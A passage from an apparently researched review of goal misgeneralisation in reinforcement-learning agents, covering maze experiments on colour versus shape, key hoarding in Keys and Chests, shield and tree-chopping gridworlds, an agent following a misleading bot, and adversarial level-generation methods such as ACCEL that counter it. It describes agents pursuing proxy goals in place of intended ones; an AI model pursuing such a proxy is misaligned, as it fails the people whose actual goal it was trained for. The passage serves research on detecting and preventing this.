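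### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young's finding that shape usually matters more seems to contradict the original yellow gem result, but the experiments differed in several ways that could affect the outcome.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture the agent receives | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
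| Width of a cell | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | About 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Stronger cue | Colour | Varies with the line's colour and the seed | Usually shape |

Resolution probably explains part of the original result, since an object of one to four pixels hardly has a shape. It can't explain all of it, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's objects were clearly visible and most of their agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

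The choice of shapes also affects the result. In Brown and Young's fitted model, if we ignore the starting value, training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the goal's value on the shape and one third on red. For a red diamond, red gets 56% and the shape 44%. If they had tested only red diamonds, they might have reported that colour outweighs shape. The other two studies each relied on a line and a gem, so their results may reflect those two drawings as much as shape in general.

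Colour encoding could also have favoured shape in Brown and Young's mazes. Their agents could see black objects, so the floor was not black. If it was white, red and blue objects would both be dark in the green channel. An agent that used this channel would see the same dark cross whether the cross was red or blue, and would appear to follow shape. On a black floor, the two crosses would not appear in any of the same channels. Nobody has run this comparison, but repeating the experiment with different floor colours would be simple.

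Brown and Young attribute the result to their *convolutional* networks, a standard design for processing images, and note that it matches the shape preference that Ritter and colleagues found. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained an agent with a convolutional network to follow one-word instructions in a three-dimensional room. They taught it a made-up word that always went with, say, a black pencil, then had it choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour, while one that had learned twenty shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classifiers favour shape because shape defines far more of the categories in their training data.

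In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), every type of network tested on simple synthetic shapes preferred colour by far over other cues. Convolutional networks therefore seem unlikely to prefer shape in general, and Brown and Young's result probably reflects their particular objects, colours and mazes.

### One seed for each training sequence

Brown and Young trained only one network for each sequence of goals. They argue that the many related sequences partly substitute for repeated seeds, which is reasonable for broad averages but less convincing for individual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that a new seed alone can reverse a preference, so the agent that still valued blue diamonds after training on red crosses might have turned out differently on another run.

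The 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis are also not fully independent. They are copies of 12 original networks with further training, so one unusual network in the first stage would affect eight of these agents. Only three one-stage agents trained on crosses, one for each colour.

Using only one seed per training sequence also makes it hard to judge the predictive model. When Brown and Young fitted separate scores to each agent, the loss fell to 0.092, compared with 0.151 for the full model fitted to the same data. Some of that gap may come from patterns the model misses, and some from differences between seeds that no model could predict from the training sequence. Training several networks on each of a few sequences would separate the two.

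The three maze studies also tested a narrow range of agents, since all of them trained convolutional networks with PPO. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their five-by-five maze may be too simple for an agent to learn anything general about objects, and they expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

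## Building a test with an imperfect proxy

An agent that runs past a moved coin saw no evidence in training against the proxy it learned. To test whether agents also keep a proxy that training partly contradicts, experimenters can add a few levels in which the proxy leads away from the reward, or use a proxy that is a means to the reward, such as a key that opens a chest. A means is worth pursuing only up to a point, but an agent can earn a good deal of reward without learning where that point is.

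### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett proposed this game in 2019. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it steps on. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward. Picking up a key earns no reward. Any key opens any chest, and an agent without a key can walk over a chest without opening it.

In training, chests far outnumber keys. Barnett reasoned that the agent would hardly need to look for chests, because it would nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. An agent that pursued only keys would therefore do well. In the test, keys far outnumber chests. Barnett also suggested using a much larger maze for the test, because collecting many keys there but opening few chests would show that the agent could still navigate. But a larger maze is also harder, so the experimenter would be changing the difficulty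 as well as the ratio of chests to keys.

Langosco di Langosco, Sharkey and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, an existing maze game. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. They described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

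They gave no counts of keys or chests to support this description. The appendix to the 2022 version adds a curve of average return, which is much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. The curve is weak evidence because even an ideal agent would take longer to reach and open chests when they are scarce. Training another agent on many-key levels would have shown how much of the drop was unavoidable.

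### What hoarding costs

Hoarding keys looks worse the more heavily late rewards are discounted. The test levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use have ten keys and three chests, so seven keys are useless. Suppose each useless key takes the mouse eight steps out of its way, or 56 steps in all. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, opening a chest 56 steps late is worth 0.99^56, or about 57%, of what opening it on time is worth. Without discounting, the delay doesn't change the chest's value.

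The next table compares two invented mice, an efficient one and a hoarder. In a training level with three keys and ten chests, the efficient mouse opens chests on moves 10, 30 and 50. The hoarder collects all three keys first, then opens chests on moves 40, 45 and 50. In a test level, the efficient mouse opens chests on moves 20, 40 and 60, and the hoarder opens them on moves 76, 96 and 116. A chest opened on move *s* adds γ^(*s*−1) to the return.

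| Level and measure | Efficient mouse | Hoarder | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, γ = 0.999 | 2.91 | 2.87 | 1.5% |
| Training, γ = 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.93 | 15% |
| Test, no discounting | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Test, γ = 0.999 | 2.89 | 2.73 | 5% |
| Test, γ = 0.99 | 2.05 | 1.17 | 43% |
| Test, no discounting, episode ends after 100 moves | 3 | 2 | 33% |

Both teams trained with γ = 0.999. At that value, hoarding lowers the agent's return by only 1.5%, so training contains evidence against hoarding, but ordinary training could easily miss it. A γ of 0.99 would make the test far more sensitive, but it would also make the hoarder's loss in training ten times as large, so the agent would be less likely to learn to hoard. Training at 0.999 and scoring at 0.99 doesn't solve the problem, because the experimenter would then be penalising the mouse for slowness that its training reward barely penalised.

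Counting needless keys is simpler, but not every key the mouse collects early is needless. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a brief detour for several keys can be the best plan. Suppose a mouse with one key can open a chest on move 10, go back for another key and open a second chest on move 40. If it picks up the other key on the way to the first chest, it opens the chests on moves 14 and 24. At γ = 0.99, the detour raises its return from 1.59 to 1.67. An experimenter should therefore count a key as needless only if the mouse already has enough keys for all the chests it can still reach.

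A mouse that collects every key, including those it doesn't need, may still value chests much more than keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest modelling the proxy as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. Suppose a mouse plans perfectly for this proxy and has three chests left to open. At γ = 0.999, an eight-step detour to collect a key reduces the value of those chests by at most 3 × (1 − 0.999^8), or about 2.4% of the value of one chest. The detour is worthwhile if the mouse values a key at more than that. Langosco di Langosco, Sharkey and colleagues concluded that their agent valued collecting keys more than opening chests. But a mouse that valued a chest forty times as much as a key would also collect every key before opening the last chest, provided it had enough time.

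Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an example with three states, that slightly overvaluing a means can also be disastrous. The agent earns nothing in a waiting state, loses 1 per step in a state that serves as the means, and earns a large reward M in a state that serves as the end. It can reach the end only through the means. After reaching the end, it returns to the waiting state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.

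If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the agent +1 in the means state instead of −1, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, but an agent that stays in the means state earns 1 per step. The best policy for the mistaken reward is to stay there forever, which is the worst policy for the true reward. Any mistaken reward above about 0.2, a hundredth of M, has the same effect.

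Marklund and colleagues trace this sensitivity to two properties of the environment: the agent can't visit the end often, and it can easily keep returning to a means that yields little reward. Many-key levels have both properties in a milder form, with keys everywhere and only three chests. But Marklund and colleagues' agent faithfully follows a flawed reward, so better training would not help, whereas in Keys and Chests the reward is correct and the agent learned to overvalue keys.

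### Other explanations for the hoarding

One commenter on the 2021 results wondered whether the agent's rule was to collect every key and then open every chest. An agent with that rule is slow, but given enough time it opens as many chests as any other agent. An agent that pursued only keys would have no reason to open a chest once it had them all. The experimenter can tell the two apart by watching what the agent does after it picks up the last key.

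The agent might also be following a rule that doesn't favour keys, such as going to the nearest object it can use. In a training level, the nearest usable object for a mouse with a key is usually a chest, so the rule works well. In a test level with ten keys and three chests, most of the nearby objects are keys, so the same rule makes the mouse collect a lot of them. To check for this, the experimenter could start a mouse with one key in its inventory and a chest closer to it than any other key, then see whether it passes up the chest, as a hoarder would.

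The game shows the agent's inventory as a row of key icons in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco di Langosco, Sharkey and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these icons while there were still chests to open. This suggests that it was drawn to things that look like keys. But it had also mistaken a display for part of the maze, which is an error of perception, and it had probably seen few icons at once in training, when it could soon use each key on a chest. Episodes like this lower the return for a reason that has little to do with the value of keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the confusion by giving the agent its inventory in a separate grid from the keys in the maze.

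How much of the maze the agent can see also matters. A commenter on Barnett's proposal predicted that an agent with a full view would learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which would also work well in the test. An agent with a memory that saw only the five-by-five patch around it would have to explore. In training, picking up every key it saw would work well, as long as it always passed a chest before the next key. In the test, the same habit would lead it to keep collecting keys.

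A narrow view therefore makes hoarding more likely but harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't know how many chests are left has a good reason to carry some spare keys. Agents with a full view can hoard too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice saw the whole level and still collected too many keys when many-key levels were rare in training.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

In the Monster Gridworld of Shah and colleagues, the means is a shield. A shield earns no reward by itself, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The agent can carry up to ten shields. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun it for long.

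Shah and colleagues trained ten networks on episodes of 25 steps, ten on episodes of 100 and ten on 200, each for at least three billion steps. They discarded the best and worst network in each group and ran the other eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected extra shields and so fewer apples, but those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. In Shah and colleagues' published video clips, these agents switch almost entirely to apples once the monsters are gone.

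The 25-step agents failed only partially. Shah and colleagues place them somewhere between an agent that always prefers shields to apples and one that pursues shields only while there are monsters. The agents could learn from short episodes that collecting shields gave no direct reward. But they had little experience of a grid without monsters, where collecting shields wastes time, so they had little opportunity to learn when to stop.

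By step 100 of a long episode, an agent may also be carrying more shields than it ever did in training. The agent observes how many shields it has, so an unusual number could disturb its behaviour whatever its goal. A useful control would start an episode with no monsters and no shields in the inventory. If the 25-step agent still went for shields, an unfamiliar inventory could not be the reason.

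Discarding the best and worst networks makes the averages steadier, but it also removes the unusual networks, which were some of the most informative in the colour and shape mazes.

### An agent that clears its own forest

The agent in Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld earns 1 for each tree it chops, on a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees. When there are *n* trees and *n* is less than ten, the probability that a new one appears in a given step is

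r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)),

with r_min = 0.000001, r_max = 0.3 and n_max = 10. This gives 0.29 for nine trees, 0.22 for five and 0.09 for one. With no trees left, the probability falls to one in a million. Chopping down half of the forest slows its growth by only about a quarter, whereas chopping the last tree all but stops it.

To measure how eagerly an agent chops, Shah and colleagues place *n* trees at random and let the agent act for 200 steps. Each tree it chops immediately grows back elsewhere, so the number of trees stays at *n*. The agent's *affinity* for trees is

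a_n = (ρ_agent − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random),

where each ρ is the average number of trees that a policy chops in such an episode. The greedy policy always goes for a tree. If a random policy chops 10 trees, the greedy policy 60 and the agent 35, the agent's affinity is 25/50, or 0.5. An affinity of 0 at *n* = 2 and 1 at *n* = 9 describes an agent that spares a small forest and harvests a large one.

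Shah and colleagues ran one learning agent on 256 copies of the grid at once, without resetting them, and distinguished four points in the agent's history.

| Point | Behaviour | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acts at random and rarely chops | Usually ten trees |
| B | Chops even when only one to three trees are left | Most grids lose all their trees |
| C | Has almost no affinity for the last one to three trees | Trees and reward recover |
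| D | Has almost no affinity at up to six trees and a high one at seven or more | Usually six to nine trees |

Up to point B, "chop as fast as possible" was close to a perfect proxy. The agent's own skill then made it imperfect. The early evidence of this was weak because trees grow back only a little more slowly in a thinner forest. The strong evidence came after the last tree had gone, when the agent had little left to learn from. If all 256 grids are empty, a new tree appears in one of them about every 3,900 steps. If the agent chops it straight away, the grid is empty again. To let the forest recover, the agent has to leave the lone tree standing until a second appears, which takes about 12 steps on average.

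With such long delays, the reward favours sparing the last tree only if the discount factor is high enough. An agent that always leaves one tree and chops the others as they appear earns at least 0.087 per step, ignoring walking time. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 8.6, far more than the 1 it would get for the last tree. At a discount factor below about 0.92, taking the last tree would be the better choice, so clearing the forest would count as correct behaviour under the training reward.

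Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training and whatever comes next as its test. On that view, the agent became good at chopping before it had the experience that would have taught it restraint. This offers a reply to a sceptic, who could object that an agent that is still learning hasn't settled on any goal and that all learners make mistakes. In runs with r_min set to 0, the agent destroyed every tree and could never recover from its mistake.

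Shah and colleagues plot a single run, chosen at random, and report the same pattern in other runs. They never released the code. In 2024 a student rebuilt the game for a course project, *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, and trained a PPO agent in it for around 100,000 steps, but had not yet tried to reproduce the deforestation.

### Following a bad guide

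The agent that follows a misleading partner comes from research on imitation. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) aimed to train an agent that could learn from others within a single episode. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order without being told what it is. The first sphere always gives a reward of 1. After that, each correct sphere gives 1 and each wrong one gives −1. After a mistake, the agent starts a new sequence from the sphere it has just entered. The correct order is also rewarded in reverse, so a random guess among the possible orders of five spheres is right one time in twelve.

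An expert bot that knows the order makes the task much easier, since the agent can follow it instead of experimenting. The bot drops out partway through episodes, which forces the agent to remember the order. The team also trained the network to predict the bot's position. This pushed the network to keep track of the bot but didn't reward the agent for following it. The extra dish grids in Cheese on a Dish similarly made the dish easier to learn.

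"Follow the bot" was an incomplete strategy in training because the bot didn't stay for the whole episode. But while it was there, it always visited the spheres in the correct order, so following it was a nearly perfect proxy. In the test, following the bot conflicted with visiting the spheres in the correct order, because Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with the anti-expert and kept it in the world for the whole episode. They ran the agent 100 times with each kind of bot, in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The agent did about as well as the expert when the expert was present, but far worse than a random policy when the anti-expert was.

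An agent that follows the anti-expert to ten spheres earns 1 for the first and loses 1 for each of the others, for a total of −8. After any mistake, it could have done better by leaving the bot and picking another sphere at random. Two of the four other spheres would have earned it a reward, so it would have had a 50% chance of being right on its next visit.

The agent observed each penalty, but its weights no longer changed during the test, so it could respond to penalties only if it had learned to do so in training. An agent that follows an expert in training rarely receives penalties. An experimenter could test the same agent without a bot. If it found the order by trial and error, it would have the skill that Shah and colleagues' definition requires, and following the anti-expert would be a much clearer case of pursuing the wrong goal. The Cultural General Intelligence Team suggested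 training with a wider range of bots, so that the agent learns to choose which ones to follow.

### Why training leaves the proxy in place

Langosco di Langosco, Sharkey and colleagues suggest that agents may favour a proxy because it gives more frequent feedback than the true reward. Keys don't obviously give more frequent feedback, because the training levels contain only half as many keys as chests and collecting a key earns no reward.

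The critic's estimates of future reward may provide the frequent feedback instead. In training, each key lets the mouse open one more chest, so the estimate should rise whenever the mouse picks one up. PPO would then reinforce the moves that led to the key, well before any chest opened. No key was ever surplus in training, so nothing there would have taught the critic that the eleventh key might be worth less than the first. Langosco di Langosco, Sharkey and colleagues examined the critic in CoinRun but not in this game, so this explanation is untested. Plotting the critic's estimate against the number of keys in the inventory, with the number of chests held fixed, would be one way to check it.

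Frequent feedback explains how an agent might come to pursue a means, but for that behaviour to survive further training, the proxy also has to be nearly optimal. The invented hoarder lost only 1.5% of its return in training, and a 25-step agent that always preferred shields would seldom have encountered a grid where that was a mistake. The Tree Gridworld gives the clearest evidence that the size of the loss matters, because the agent there did give up fast chopping after it had lost nearly all of the reward that way.

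These results rest on less evidence than the CoinRun result, which researchers found in networks from three different teams. The first Keys and Chests result mostly describes what the researchers saw, and the other three games come from a single paper. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. The cultural-transmission agent is an exception, because its designers were trying to build a good imitator.

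Of these three games, Shah and colleagues varied the amount of contrary experience while keeping everything else the same only in the Monster Gridworld. They tested just three episode lengths, and the agents had already stopped hoarding shields at the second, so the length needed could be anywhere between 25 and 100 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of many-key levels in training much more finely in Keys and Chests.

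## Varying how often the proxy fails in training

Experimenters can start with a perfect proxy, add levels in which it fails, and train new agents at each proportion of these levels. They can then plot the agents' behaviour against that proportion and look for the point where the agents switch to the intended goal. This method is finer than comparing a few episode lengths.

### Moving a few coins

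Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of each agent's training levels. They then tested all the agents on levels with randomly placed coins. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels ran past the coin far less often than agents that had only seen it at the end of the level, and larger shares helped further. The 2021 version of the paper already included this experiment, and one reader estimated from the plot that 2% cut the rate of goal misgeneralisation to about a third.

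The agents trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is 2,000 levels. An agent that ignores the coin and runs right would still hit it by accident in many of these. The blind policy of Armstrong and colleagues took 55.5% of random coins, and at that rate ignoring the coin would lose reward in only about 0.9% of the training levels.

The agent may spend a lot of time in those levels, though. Reaching the end without the coin doesn't finish the episode, so the agent can stay at the wall until the 1,000-step limit. If it does, and every other level takes 100 steps, the 0.9% of levels where it misses the coin make up about 8% of its experience.

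The same reader noticed that capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, became more common as the share of randomly placed coins rose. Perhaps, as the reader suggested, the agents had learned that running right was no longer enough but weren't yet skilled enough to do anything better. Or an agent looking for a coin may hesitate or turn back when it can't see one, which exposes it to monsters for longer. Further training might distinguish the two explanations, since failures caused only by lack of practice should disappear.

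The published counts are not enough to resolve this, because they leave out deaths on the test levels. If those deaths also rose, that alone would have lowered the misgeneralisation rate, because an agent that dies before reaching the coin can't run past it.

### Enlarging the cheese region

In the maze, Langosco and colleagues varied how far the cheese could be from the corner instead of how often it was elsewhere. They placed it at random within a region in the upper right, and increased the region's size from 1 (the corner itself) to 16. The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew but, somewhat to the researchers' surprise, kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

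A mouse that looks for cheese only within the region still finds it in every training level, even though a region just two cells wide puts the cheese outside the corner cell in most of them. In CoinRun, the random coins were rare, but they could be anywhere in the level, as in the test. This difference makes the result less surprising than it looks next to CoinRun.

Training also included mazes of several sizes, and a region of the same width covers a different share of each. A five-by-five region covers about 15% of a maze 13 cells wide and 4% of one 25 cells wide. An experimenter who repeats this sweep should either fix the maze size or report the results for each size separately.

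Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two kinds of variation in an appendix. They mixed ordinary levels, where the cheese was in the corner, with exceptions, where it was somewhere in a square region around the corner. They then widened that region until it covered the whole maze. Ordinary training did badly on the fully random test at every width, so widening the region doesn't solve the problem when exceptions are rare enough.

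### A mouse with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese in the top right five-by-five region of the maze, so the corner was a useful but imperfect proxy for the cheese's location. In new mazes, the network sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner and occasionally to neither.

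The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. They then tried to predict the mouse's choice by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They used three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
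- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

The prediction was right in 82.4% of held-out mazes. A baseline that always guessed "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the three distances avoids a little over a third of the baseline's errors.

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A mouse that planned the quickest route to a reward would have no use for this distance, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. They found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen other networks trained with different regions.

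A success rate of 71% might therefore come from a mouse that is reliable when the cheese is near and unreliable when it is far. That rate would then depend heavily on where the tester puts the cheese, and two testers could reach quite different estimates of how often the proxy must fail in training before the mouse switches to the intended goal.

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of activity, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers picked out by eye eleven channels that were active at the position of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced their activity with activity from another maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, compared with 40% when it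 was in a different place.

They could even steer the mouse by raising a single number, out of 32,768, in one of the channels. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there, but some places were hard to steer it to. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

This corner-seeking mouse can recognise cheese but still ignores it when it is far from the corner. That makes it much easier to argue that the mouse fails because it has the wrong goal rather than because it lacks the ability to recognise cheese.

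### From one exception in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, over a much wider range. They used the three gridworlds described earlier: the corner maze (called Cheese in the Corner), Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. One generator produced ordinary levels and another produced mostly distinguishing ones. Each training level came from the second generator with probability α. They tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 levels from the second generator.

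The ordinary training method here is *domain randomisation*. The program draws a new batch of levels from a fixed mix, lets the agent play them, updates the network with PPO and repeats. A run of 200 million steps has about 6,100 rounds of 256 levels each, or roughly 1.6 million levels. The mouse therefore sees about 16 exceptions in training at α = 0.00001 and about 16,000 at α = 0.01.

In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents misgeneralised until α reached around 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation. In Cheese in the Corner at α = 1%, the mouse still went to the corner even after training on thousands of levels with the cheese elsewhere in the maze. It lost at most 1% of the available reward by doing so, which is the situation that Theorem 1 describes.

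Results in the appendix confirm that test returns were low mainly because agents pursued the proxy, since their proxy return on the same levels rose as exceptions became rarer. The number of keys that agents carried in Keys and Chests also rose as exceptions became rarer.

More training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.1%, training past the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped agents from misgeneralising, as expected with a smaller ε. When exceptions were even rarer, extra training brought diminishing returns, and even 1,500 million steps did not match what most of the adversarial methods described below achieved in 200 million.

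### Why 2% can be enough in CoinRun

A threshold of 10% in one maze is compatible with the large gain at 2% in CoinRun, partly because the two results measure different things. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. Raising the share reduced it further, so some misgeneralisation must have remained at 2%. They tested no smaller share above zero, and CoinRun agents may well ignore exceptions too when the share is 0.1%.

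The threshold also depends on how easily the network learns each goal. For example, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues added dish grids in Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training needed more exceptions even though neither goal had changed. Nobody has compared how easily networks learn the coin and the right-hand end with how easily they learn the cheese and the corner, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold.

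The agents also encountered the exceptions differently. The CoinRun agents replayed a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so they saw the same 2,000 exceptions repeatedly and could spend up to 1,000 steps in each. In the gridworlds, the generator kept drawing new levels, and an episode lasted at most 128 steps. A useful experiment would match the two environments on the number of exceptions, how often they repeat and the share of time agents spend in them. Until someone runs it, a designer can't take either 2% or 10% as a safe figure for a third environment.

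### Training against an adversary

In domain randomisation, exceptions affect training only in proportion to how often they occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use an *adversary*, a second part of the training program, to search for training levels where the agent's regret is high. A corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret close to 1 when the cheese is within easy reach elsewhere. The adversary will therefore keep choosing levels of the second kind until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

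The formal objective is *minimax expected regret*. Let G(π; Λ) be the average regret of policy π on a mix of levels Λ. For each policy, take the mix that makes this regret largest, then look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)].

Theorem 2 says that every policy within ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best possible true return in deployment. The proof is short:

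1. If the agent observes the whole level, some policy plays every level optimally and has no regret anywhere. The minimum is therefore 0.

2. A policy within ε of the minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the worst one.

3. The deployment mix is one of those mixes, so the policy falls at most ε short of the best return there.

The share α no longer matters. When 2% of levels are exceptions, ordinary training might allow a mouse that always runs to the corner, but an adversary can fill the mix with exceptions and raise that mouse's regret to nearly 1. The adversary can also raise the regret of a mouse that ignores the cheese in only half of the exceptions, by choosing just that half.

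Theorem 1 shows that ordinary training might return a bad policy, whereas Theorem 2 covers every policy that nearly solves the minimax problem. Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm will find one, and it assumes that the adversary can choose any level and that the reward is correct in all of them. If the adversary always comes within η of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. It can weaken much more if the agent sees only part of the level, because the agent then has no incentive to push its regret in easier levels below the irreducible regret of the hardest mix of levels.

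It matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimising the agent's return. Return is lowest in mazes where walls cut off the cheese, and the mouse can learn nothing from those. An adversary that correctly measures regret ignores them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimises return. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents it trained did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

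### Replaying and editing levels

A real adversary can't search every mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations, a robust version of *prioritised level replay* and ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels"). Both keep a buffer of 4,096 levels, each with an estimate of the agent's current regret.

1. In a generating round, the program draws new levels from the ordinary training mix. The agent plays them without learning from them. The program estimates the regret in each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.

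2. In a replay round, the program draws levels from the buffer, favouring high regret. The agent plays them, PPO updates the network, and the program revises the estimates.

3. ACCEL follows each replay round with an editing round. It copies the levels the agent has just played and makes twelve small random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting cell. It then estimates the regret in the copies and keeps the best candidates.

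With level replay, about one round in three is a replay round, while ACCEL replays levels about as often as it generates new ones. At α = 1%, a batch of 256 new levels contains two or three exceptions. While the mouse still runs to the corner, these have by far the highest regret, so they stay in the buffer and the mouse plays them repeatedly. Level replay can only reuse the exceptions it has found, whereas ACCEL can also edit an exception to make many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary level into an exception, so ACCEL still had to find the first one by chance.

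Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The *oracle-latest* estimator gets it from a program that solves the level, then subtracts the agent's latest average return. The *max-latest* estimator instead starts from the agent's highest return so far, which works in any game but can be lower than the best possible return.

| Environment | Share of exceptions that ordinary training needs | ACCEL with exact best returns | ACCEL with best returns so far |
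|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | Robust at every positive share tested | Robust at 1% |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Robust at every positive share tested | More robust than ordinary training |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Robust at every positive share tested | Worse than ordinary training |

The smallest nonzero share of training levels where the proxy failed was one in 100,000. Level replay also helped. In Cheese in the Corner it was robust at 1% with either estimator, but it generally needed more such levels than ACCEL with exact returns. Making the dish easier to see had greatly harmed ordinary training but made little difference to the adversarial methods.

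The adversarial methods had the advantage of more computing time. All methods used the same number of steps for learning, but the adversaries also needed the agent to play levels that it didn't learn from, so a run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes instead of 40. The extra time probably doesn't fully explain the better results, because in Cheese on a Dish, more than seven times as much ordinary training didn't close the gap at the lowest shares.

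### When the adversary picks the wrong levels

In Keys and Chests, estimating regret from past returns removed the benefit, because the estimates were too low in the levels that should reveal that an agent is hoarding keys.

As an invented example, suppose an agent always opens one of the three chests in a level with many keys. If we ignore discounting, its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0 because its best return so far equals its current return. In a level with many chests, the same agent usually opens two but once opened three, so its estimated regret is 1. The adversary will keep the second level and discard the first, although the agent has more to learn from the first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this adversary did fail to increase the share of many-key levels.

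ACCEL suffered more from the bad estimates than level replay did, seemingly because it copies and varies levels and so could fill the buffer with more of the wrong kind. The exact estimator avoided the problem, but it needs a program that solves each level, and no such program exists for most tasks that people would want an agent to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return, or using the critic's predictions.

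### When no training level separates the goals

An adversary that only replays levels doesn't help at α = 0, because the proxy never fails in the training levels. Some information has to come from outside those levels, and researchers have tried several ways of supplying it.

One approach is to let the adversary create the missing levels. In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave ACCEL a final edit that could put the cheese anywhere in the maze, or switch a level between many keys and many chests. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the training mix contained none, and it could prevent misgeneralisation. Another version, whose final edit produced a distinguishing level only with probability α, did worse than standard ACCEL because the edit turned most copies of distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones.

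Free editing makes the problem easier by turning a perfect proxy into an imperfect one. The designer still has to think of letting the cheese move, and has to supply a correct reward when it does. But they don't have to guess that the mouse will go for the corner, because once they specify what can vary, the adversary finds out which variations matter.

The method of Armstrong and colleagues, described earlier, relies on a person's choice between two candidate reward functions and uses no reward from the new levels. After the choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward. In one level where the standard agent kept jumping at the far wall, this agent went back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues didn't report results for an agent trained directly on random coins, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible improvement the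 method achieved. The method also needs new levels in which the candidates disagree, and someone who knows which candidate is right.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a simulated mouse for 50 million steps with the cheese in a region of the upper right corner. They then showed examples of its runs as text to GPT-4 Turbo, rather than to a person, explained that the mouse was meant to reach the cheese, and asked how this might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its position were indistinguishable in training.

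The researchers then had the mouse play 158 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and asked GPT-4 to pick the run it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 tended to pick the run it saw second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They used these preferences to train a *reward model*, a network that assigns rewards so that the preferred run gets the higher total. The mouse then trained for its last 25 million steps back in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's own reward.

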